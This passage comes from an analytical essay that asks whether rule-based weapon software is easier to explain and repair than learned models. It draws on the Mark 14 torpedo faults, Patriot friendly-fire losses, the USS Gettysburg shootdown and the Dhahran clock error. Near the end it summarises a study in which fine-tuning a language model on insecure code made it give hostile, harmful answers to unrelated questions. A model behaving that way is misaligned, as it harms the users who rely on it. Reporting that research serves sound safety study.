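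Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines from Pearl Harbor, used these messages and his captains' reports to ask for permission to switch off the magnetic feature. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, gave the order. *Torpedoes* dates it to 24 July 1943, but Cox, the Naval Submarine League and The Submarine Review all give 24 June. June seems right, because other events that summer make more sense if submarines leaving Pearl Harbor in early July had already switched the feature off. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who commanded the submarines of the Southwest Pacific and had worked on the exploder's design, resisted the change until December 1943 according to the Naval Submarine League, or until the spring of 1944 according to *Torpedoes*.

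### Square hits that did nothing

Switching off the magnetic feature stopped the premature explosions and left the torpedoes relying on the contact mechanism alone. That mechanism's worst failure came on 24 July 1943, when USS Tinosa, under Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, met a very large Japanese tanker. Tinosa had left on patrol on 7 July, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tinosa I (SS-283)*, about two weeks after the June date of Nimitz's order.

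Daspit's first shots stopped the tanker, which gave him time to experiment. He moved to a position square to its side, fired one torpedo after another and wrote down what each did. In his patrol report, quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, he wrote of the eighth torpedo, "Hit. No apparent effect." The eleventh struck near the stern, turned right and jumped out of the water about 100 feet away. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," he added. He fired 15 torpedoes in all, claimed 12 hits, and brought his last remaining torpedo home for examination.

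The experts at Pearl Harbor found nothing wrong with the torpedo. This was useful because it suggested that the fault lay in the design rather than in damage or poor maintenance. Inspecting a stationary torpedo could not show what happened on impact at 46 knots.

To find out why torpedoes were failing, Lockwood's staff fired some at a cliff on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe on 31 August 1943. The first two exploded and the third did not. A diver attached a line to the unexploded warhead. The men raised it, took it apart and found that the impact had bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism.

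They also dropped warheads without explosives onto steel plates. *Torpedoes* gives the height as 900 feet, and other accounts give 90. The larger figure is almost certainly a misprint, because a 90-foot fall ends at about 45 knots, almost exactly the torpedo's speed, while a 900-foot fall would end at more than 140. About seven in ten exploders failed when they struck squarely. The Bureau reached the same diagnosis in Chesapeake Bay by firing torpedoes at armour plates.

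The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. When the torpedo stopped suddenly, the pin's momentum drove it against its guides, and friction or bent metal kept it from striking the cap hard enough. A glancing hit was gentler, so it was more likely to detonate the torpedo than a square hit. The same contact mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots the forces in a square hit were almost twice as large.

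The contact failures were a regression caused by an increase in speed rather than by a repair. Newport had fixed the friction problem in the late 1930s with a stronger spring, but the spring was no longer enough once torpedoes became faster. Heavier warheads had upset the depth control in much the same way. Even a machine with only a few dozen important parts was evidently complicated enough to have such faults.

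Captains could reduce the failures at once by aiming for oblique hits. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter firing-pin parts from aluminium alloy, and the Bureau combined these with a stronger spring. A later version replaced the pin with an electrical switch. The first repaired exploders went to sea in September 1943. By January 1944 the torpedo was performing well almost everywhere, and it stayed in service until 1980.

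### Why the diagnosis took so long

After any of the three faults, as after bad aim, a captain could usually report only that the ship had sailed on. He could not tell from one attack which of the four was the cause, and the faults also hid each other. When a torpedo passed far beneath a ship, its contact exploder was not tested. Sometimes a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran under it instead and the magnetic feature set it off there, so two errors produced a successful attack. Once the torpedoes ran shallower, the magnetic feature often set them off before they hit the ship, which kept the contact exploder's fault hidden.

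The Bureau was slow, but the evidence was unclear. In mid-1943 Pearl Harbor's own submarine command reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots, with over 600 hits. Using the same equipment, some captains hit with more than 60 percent of their torpedoes and others with less than 10 percent, which looks like a difference in skill. About 40 percent of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when captains had trouble judging a target's course or seeing what a torpedo had done.

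The dispute itself made these records partly unreliable. Cox recounts that senior officers refused most captains' requests to disable the magnetic feature. Some captains disabled it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. An analyst comparing their reports could not know which exploder settings had produced which results. Sargo's captain had disabled the feature on his first patrol, 18 months before Nimitz's order, and got into considerable trouble for it.

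*Damn the torpedoes*, a thesis on the affair, argues that the U.S. Navy's denial was inevitable and draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on high-risk technologies. The German experience gives this some support. Germany's torpedoes had almost the same three faults, and its navy's shore establishment reacted in many of the same ways, although Germany convicted four senior officers by court martial.

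Still, "inevitable" is too strong, because other secret military projects involved outside organizations. The Naval Submarine League's history gives the example of radar, which the Naval Research Laboratory was developing in secret at about the same time. The laboratory shared its work fully with the Army Signal Corps and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937. The Bureau of Ordnance itself brought in outside companies for its equally secret gunnery computers. Newport had no outside engineers who could question its use of a pressure-based recorder to test a pressure-based depth gear.

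The Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, came to a similar view. He wrote to Newport that the failure to question an untested design showed "a lack of practical appreciation of the problems involved". He ordered that from then on the Bureau adopt no torpedo device until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

### Torpedoes that turned back

A torpedo whose steering fails can run in a circle and return to the submarine that fired it. No identification system can prevent this kind of friendly fire, because the torpedo cannot tell one hull from another. Cox counts circular runs as the Mark 14's fourth major problem and says that the Navy never completely solved it, although no circling Mark 14 is known to have sunk an American submarine.

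Two submarines sank after circular runs by their own torpedoes. USS Tullibee went down on 26 March 1944, and the type of torpedo is unknown. The loss of USS Tang is much better documented. The Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, dates it to 24 October 1944, while On Eternal Patrol puts the attack in the early hours of the 25th. Tang was in the strait between China and Formosa (now Taiwan) with two torpedoes left, both Mark 18s, a newer electric type. The crew withdrew to a safe distance and spent about an hour checking them. They inspected the gyroscopes and found the steering gear moving freely.

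The first of the two torpedoes ran straight, but the second swung sharply left as soon as it cleared the tube. Tang's captain, Richard O'Kane, called for emergency speed and tried to turn out of its path, but it struck near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. According to Cold War Boats, 78 men died and nine survived as prisoners.

The torpedo's exploder armed after about 200 yards of travel, or 12 seconds, to give the submarine time to get clear. This safeguard measured how far the torpedo had traveled rather than its distance from the submarine, and the two match only if the torpedo goes straight. At 29 knots it would have covered about 330 yards in 20 seconds while staying close to Tang. With the Mark 14's arming distance of 450 yards, which takes about 28 seconds to cover at that speed, it would probably have hit Tang without exploding.

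The longer a torpedo's arming distance, the farther away a target must be for the torpedo to work. Tang had fired at ships only 600 to 700 yards away earlier that night. When the Bureau proposed raising the Mark 14's arming distance to 700 yards to prevent premature explosions, the commanders in the Pacific refused.

An anti-circular-run mechanism deals with the danger more directly. It typically disarms or stops the torpedo once it has turned too far from its launch course, while allowing for any turn the crew intended. Such mechanisms existed before 1944. The older Mark 3 exploder had one, and the Mark 15, the destroyers' torpedo, had its own protection against circular runs, but the Navy never gave that protection to the Mark 14. According to NavWeaps, designers after the war included an anti-circular feature in the Mark 35 homing torpedo to keep it from turning back on the ship that launched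 it. Some modern weapons apply the same principle by placing fixed limits around a component that may go wrong.

The inquiry into Tang's loss had very little evidence because the explosion had destroyed the torpedo and the submarine lay 180 feet down. The Navy's report relies mainly on an account that O'Kane wrote from memory about a year later, after his release from a Japanese prison camp, and on the other survivors' recollections.

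### Premise 1 after the Mark 14

In some ways the Mark 14 supports premise 1, that engineers with good records can trace a wrong decision to a condition that a person wrote. Each of its three main faults came from something an outsider could judge in isolation: the position of an opening, the direction a pin moved, and an assumption about the earth's magnetic field. Because every torpedo shared the design, three shots at a net revealed the depth error, and three at a cliff produced the dud that explained the contact failures. A few design changes then fixed the whole stock.

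But the torpedo's fixed behaviour did not help investigators find the fault until someone measured it independently. The net was cruder than the recorder, but it succeeded because it did not depend on water pressure. Modern air-defence software can keep far better records than a torpedo, which is destroyed when it explodes, but those records may share the recorder's weakness. If a radar merges the echoes of two aircraft into one track and the log stores only the track, a replay will reproduce the wrong decision and show every rule working correctly. Investigators would need evidence from outside the system, such as the aircraft's own flight data, to see that the track was false. Premise 1 should therefore require an independent record of what happened, as well as a record of what the software received.

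Finding a fault also requires someone willing to look for it. The Bureau designed the torpedo, ran the tests and judged the complaints, and the net test happened only because an admiral outside the Bureau arranged it. A learned model would need the same kind of independent testing, so written rules have no advantage on this point.

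## Friendly fire by rule-based air defences: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses the Aegis system, shot down another Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Patriot and Aegis both follow written rules, and official investigators examined all three losses, so these cases show how far investigators can trace a real accident to a rule.

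### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Patriot crews in the Iraq war were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Tornado's crew died because the software misclassified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The descending Tornado met all the criteria. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming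 straight at them, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The inquiry board thought the criteria were much too broad. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the battery only needed to recognise those that Iraq might use. McCarthy (2013), in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, suggests that the software had to detect many kinds of missile because the Army stations Patriot units around the world. On this view, the criteria were reasonable for general use, but nobody had narrowed them for Iraq.

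A reply to the battery's encrypted IFF interrogation, known as Mode 4, would have prevented the mistake. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had replied to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use them.

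The battery could also have queried the Tornado in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but it had not loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. If the Tornado's transponder had lost all power, however, it would not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them identify a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

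It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds. The two sources may have measured from different points. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been much more useful with a minute available than with 10 seconds, but it would have been risky if the missile had been real.

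The American and British inquiries shared evidence but emphasized different causes. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, and its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot and how the Army had set it up and used it. Both views fit the same chain of events. Tracing the decision shows that the software needed both a missile-like flight profile and no IFF reply to classify the aircraft as a missile, but people still have to judge whether the profile was too broad or the transponder should have worked.

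### How a safeguard led to an automatic launch

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before it fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this arrangement contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

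An automatic launch required a track classified as a ballistic missile, a battery in automatic mode and a launcher at ready. Putting launchers on standby removed only the last condition. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters, who wanted the crews to prepare for a possible engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The other two conditions already held, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. According to Hawley, the director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it under pressure.

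There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor, a PAC-3, destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for the missile and found Lieutenant Nathan White's nearby F/A-18 instead. If this account is right, a perfect IFF system would not have corrected the false track, because no aircraft was at that position to reply.

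Central Command's published summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gave a different account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it. These reports made both batteries and the command centre more confident that they were tracking a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile.

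Hawley's account is more convincing on this point, because a false track would explain the mistake. His team had also read documents from the official inquiries. But he published his account 14 years after the event, and the Army's full report remains classified. In either version, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both used the same type of radar and software, so one was a poor check on the other.

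The launch logic worked as its programmers intended. The director mistakenly expected "ready" to mean "prepare", but in automatic mode it meant "fire". Commanders could have used Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, but Hawley argues that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle the details of an engagement. Standby was meant to keep the speed of automatic mode while adding a human check, but it relied on everyone in the chain remembering which mode the batteries were in.

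The inquiries also disagreed about blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted, even though its investigators had found that soldiers violated launch procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

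The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, then withdrew their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile hits, so this largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Patriot units fired no more missiles in the campaign, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

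### Rare errors and even rarer targets

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Eight of the engagements were confirmed successes and the ninth was a probable success.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent, were friendly fire. Two events are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they show how a small error rate can become a large share of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was roughly one mistaken engagement for every 20,000 sorties, which might look excellent in a test report. The share was still high because there were only nine real targets. The Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations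 of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could be expected to occur somewhere.

The Board identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- The main air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Its operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust it.

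The Board found the IFF weakness itself unsurprising but "remains puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a robust fix. It recommended repairing Mode 4, providing safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over engagements.

The Board's report raises a problem for premise 1. Patriot's software followed written rules, yet the Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. Those incidents included one in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, so the remark is not only about Patriot's software. Still, fixed rules alone did not give the investigators a complete explanation.

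### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Automation bias is unjustified reliance on an automated system. It leads people to monitor the system poorly and accept its recommendations without enough thought. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, examined the role of automation bias in the Patriot shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas. Vane wanted to know how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

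Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched Patriot training. They traced the problem to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but software upgrades did not fully correct this, and operators' training and procedures did not account for it. The Army had great confidence in Patriot because of its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, although a software clock error had contributed to a deadly failure in that war. Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

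Training made crews good at set routines. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" that took the place of judgement, and the Army's personnel system often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

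Automatic mode also suited Patriot badly. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many kinds of aircraft and tracks are more ambiguous. The mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its official operating mode.

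Hawley is not a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the accidents seemed to prove him right. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently criticised training crews to trust the system. It is harder to say how much better a sceptical crew could have done. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one display, one working IFF mode and poor communications. Doubting the system's label would have given them a reason to wait, but they had few ways to find out what the track was.

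People can also trust automation too little. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators if they checked every engagement, and he favours automatic operation in that situation. He wants crews to learn from difficult cases when to trust the system and when to question it. This training also matters for learned models, because an operator with seconds to decide sees only a label on a screen, whether the software is rule-based or learned.

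### USS Gettysburg and the jets marked "unknown"

Gettysburg's captain personally decided to fire, whereas the launch that killed White was automatic. The cruiser commanded air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, it fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier, having mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two crew members of one jet ejected just before a missile struck it. The other missile missed the second jet by one or two aircraft lengths. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

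IFF could have shown that the jets were friendly, and so could Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft exchange their positions and tracks. Both had been failing for weeks. As The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts, crew members told investigators that the IFF display sometimes showed old data, left out replies in the newer encrypted Mode 5, or failed to match replies to tracks. Nobody reported these failures properly up the chain of command, and the people on duty when the ship fired did not know that IFF was not working.

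A shift change in the ship's combat information centre added to the problem. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly.

Air Force Times published a fuller timeline based on the 152-page investigation. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening, a few hours before the shots. The Houthis responded to American strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. Some later messages went unacknowledged. By the time the two jets approached the carrier, observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Radar coverage was also weaker than usual because Gettysburg had reduced its own while a helicopter landed, and the group's airborne early-warning aircraft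 had radar trouble.

Neither The War Zone nor Air Force Times explains how an "unknown" contact came to be identified as a cruise missile. An Aegis rule may have contributed, or people may have made the identification themselves because they expected an attack. Investigators identified an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The operators therefore treated the absence of a friendly signal as information about the aircraft, when it was a sign of a fault on their own ship.

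Gettysburg was unfamiliar with the rest of the strike group, which made such mistakes harder to catch. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. One strike-group official told investigators that earlier joint training had moved through a list of exercises too quickly for anyone to learn from what went wrong. After the shots began, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

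Investigators blamed the ship's captain most heavily. The War Zone quotes them calling his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited him, and that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency.

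The Navy later discovered that the IFF problem extended beyond Gettysburg. A senior officer told reporters that the software fault, which affected how IFF worked with other systems, existed "across the board". The Navy said that it had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including the IFF fault. It also began 15 training initiatives. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little integrated training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, and does not mention the software.

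### How much traceable code explained

The table sorts the main causes of the three losses. "Rule" refers to instructions in the software, "sensor" to the equipment and signals that supply its data, and "interface" to what people could see or how the system interpreted their commands.

| Cause | Tornado, March 2003 | F/A-18, April 2003 | F/A-18, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Missile criteria too broad for Iraq | Automatic launch once a launcher was ready | Fleet-wide fault in IFF software |
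| Sensor | Transponder gave no reply, probably after a power failure | Radar interference created a false track | Link 16 unreliable; radar coverage reduced |
| Interface | No cockpit warning of the IFF failure; no data link to headquarters | "Ready" acted as an order to fire | Friendly jets appeared as "unknown" |
| Training | Crews learned to trust the system, not to spot false alarms | Director unaware or forgetful of the automatic launch | Seven of 45 days with the strike group |
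| Command | Weak rules of engagement; air routes planned without regard to Patriot's position | Launchers on standby but batteries left in automatic mode | IFF failures not reported; wrong decision to fire |

The Tornado's misclassification is the clearest support for premise 1. The British board could name the criteria that the aircraft had met, explain why they were so broad and say how they should have been different. With a large learned classifier, the board would have had no written criteria to judge. The board also had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, the kind of independent evidence that investigators of the Mark 14 torpedo had lacked.

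Written rules helped less with the F/A-18 over Iraq. The launch logic was simple enough to state in a sentence, and it explained why the missile had fired, but investigators had to ask people what the director had meant by "ready". The false track that began the sequence came from radar interference, and a learned classifier using the same radar data could have received it too.

The Gettysburg case is more ambiguous. Engineers found and corrected faults in the IFF software, and readable code presumably made that easier, but the Navy has not described how they did it. The crew had been seeing the symptoms for some time before the ship fired. Better reporting would have warned the people on duty that night, even if nobody had yet found the cause in the code.

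Most of the other causes in the table are outside the software. Investigators found them through witness statements, wreckage, communications and training records, and could have done the same if the weapons had used learned models. Written rules therefore made only part of these accidents easier to explain, though it was an important part.

They also did not guarantee that the Army would act on what it knew. The Army had evidence of Patriot's misclassification problem before the war. Some time after the war it tested a new software release meant to correct many of the deficiencies, and Hawley reports that similar friendly-fire incidents were still far too frequent. Part of the reason was that programme managers had to plan how to correct hardware and software faults before the Army would release a system, but the Army's independent evaluator had no authority to demand a similar plan from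 the commands responsible for training.

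## Repairing a fault: changing a rule and retraining a model

Premise 2 was that engineers can change a faulty rule without disturbing the rest of the software. Patriot's failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, tests this well because the fault was tiny and investigators traced it to individual machine instructions. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery did not engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the failure in 1992.

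### A tenth of a second in 24 bits

Once Patriot's radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next. The radar then processed only the echoes from a window, called the range gate, around that point. An echo inside the window confirmed that the object was a Scud. The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and on the time since the last detection, so an error in the time moved the window.

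The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, where the digits of a tenth never end (0.000110011001100...), just as those of a third never end in decimal. Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had 24 bits, so the software kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the loss at about 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

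Over 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, and 3.6 million × 0.0000000954 seconds is about 0.34 seconds. The table combines the number of ticks with figures from GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

| Hours running | Clock ticks | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
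| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The 55-metre shift after eight hours was 20 percent of the window, which implies a window about 275 metres across. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, or about 137 metres, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its window had shifted by about two and a half times its width.

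The distances in GAO's table assume a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The Scud was well outside the window at either speed.

### An improvement made in only some places

GAO's explanation leaves open why the timing error did not cancel out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if the software had made the same error in both times, subtracting one from the other would have removed nearly all of it. The computer scientist Robert Skeel traced the problem to an incomplete software change in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. Programmers had modified Patriot's roughly 20-year-old software several times for the Gulf so that it could cope with fast ballistic missiles. One change added a subroutine, a reusable piece of code, that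 converted the clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them.

Suppose that after 100 hours two pulses are exactly one second apart, at 360,000 and 360,001 seconds. The old conversion gives 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567, which are still one second apart to within about a millionth of a second. If the software uses the old conversion for the first pulse and the new one for the second, it subtracts 359,999.6567 from 360,001 and gets 1.3433 seconds. It then looks for the Scud more than half a kilometre too far along its path.

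The old code was therefore consistently wrong, which was almost harmless for tracking. A partial improvement made the error dangerous. This regression came from changing written code one small calculation at a time, the method recommended in premise 2.

A short test would probably have missed the fault, because the window was only seven metres off after an hour of running. The designers had expected Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, and the Army did not run an endurance test until after the war.

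### Five days to correct, ten to deliver

The first sign of the fault came from Israel, whose commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data, which showed the 20 percent shift after eight hours of operation. It released corrected software on 16 February, only five days later.

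Delivery took twice as long. The Army had to arrange wartime air and ground transport, and the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Installing each new version also meant shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours.

A simpler remedy was to switch the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and would have kept the window in place by resetting the clock to zero. But officials assumed that American crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time, and they did not use the Israeli data to calculate when tracking would fail. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Anyone with the Israeli figure could have calculated the limit, because a 20 percent shift after eight hours implies a 50 percent shift after 20 hours.

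### When a change to written code stays local

Programmers try to keep changes local by dividing software into modules, each of which does one job. Other code uses a module only through its interface, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it must return. If Patriot had converted its clock time in a single module, one improvement would have applied in all six or so places that needed it, and the times of both pulses would have been equally accurate.

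The other protection is regression testing. Engineers keep a collection of inputs with their correct outputs and run all of them after every change. If a case that used to pass now fails, the change has broken something. The tests catch faults only in the kinds of situation they cover, so Patriot's would have needed a case in which the system clock had been running for several days.

Another advantage of written rules is that an engineer can work out in advance which tracks a change will relabel. Suppose she raises the dive limit from 10 degrees to 15 in the invented rule that marked a diving friendly jet as hostile. The jet, diving at 12 degrees, is no longer marked hostile. She also knows, without running anything, that the only other tracks whose labels will change are fast ones with no valid IFF reply that are diving at more than 10 degrees and no more than 15. The rule will now miss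 any missile in that band, but she can describe this risk before making the change and ask a missile expert whether it is acceptable.

This fails when other parts of the system depend on the old behaviour. The dependence may be in the code, as at Dhahran, in a shared table of values, or in the timing of two processes. It may also be outside the software. Putting Patriot's launchers on standby in 2003 was a sensible safeguard, but it failed because the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Fixing one fault can also expose another, as when the Mark 14 torpedo began to run at the right depth and exploded early.

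Premise 2 therefore needs a condition. Engineers can usually work out which cases a change to a written rule will affect, if the rule is in one place and they know what else relies on it. In a large, old program that many people have modified, it is hard to know what else relies on a rule. The Navy's repair bill for Aegis after the Gettysburg shootdown gives some idea of what such work can cost.

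### Four ways to repair a learned model

Developers can repair a learned model by retraining it on better data, fine-tuning it, editing its weights directly, or filtering its inputs or outputs.

**Retraining** means adding examples of the situation that the model got wrong and running the training procedure again. **Fine-tuning** takes less computation because developers start from the existing weights and continue training on a smaller set of new examples. Both can disturb old behaviour, because training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the examples it is given, and the model uses the same weights for everything else. If the new examples are all of school buses, the model may get worse at recognising ambulances. Developers usually mix in plenty of old examples to guard against this.

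In the same invented example, reducing the four-weight classifier's speed weight from 0.9 to 0.7 would stop it from labelling the friendly jet hostile. But it would also make the classifier miss a hostile aircraft flying at 320 metres per second and 5,000 metres, diving at 5 degrees and sending no valid reply. That aircraft's total would fall from 3.33, which is correctly above the threshold of 3.0, to 2.69. The new weight changes the total of every moving track, whatever its altitude or dive angle. An engineer can still calculate which tracks will change label when there are four weights, but with millions she has to run the new model on test cases to find out.

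A retrained model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases the old model got right. Suppose the old model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and the new one classifies 9,600 correctly. The new model may have corrected 300 old mistakes and introduced 200 new ones. If the new mistakes are mostly on friendly vehicles, the new model is worse for preventing friendly fire. Developers therefore need to compare the two models case by case.

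Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code alone therefore did not cause the effect, and a reviewer who checked only the code could not have told the two training sets apart.

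That training data was deliberately bad, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often a genuine repair goes wrong. Side effects also depend on the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor* (2025), compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved considerably more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the new model's outputs had moved from the old model's on the new task. Developers can measure and limit that shift, though they still cannot predict from it which abilities will suffer.

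Editing a model's weights directly comes closest to changing a single rule. Some methods treat a layer of a language model roughly as a lookup table that takes in the pattern for a subject and returns facts about it. They calculate a small change to the weights so that the layer returns a new fact for one subject, while changing the answers for other subjects as little as possible.

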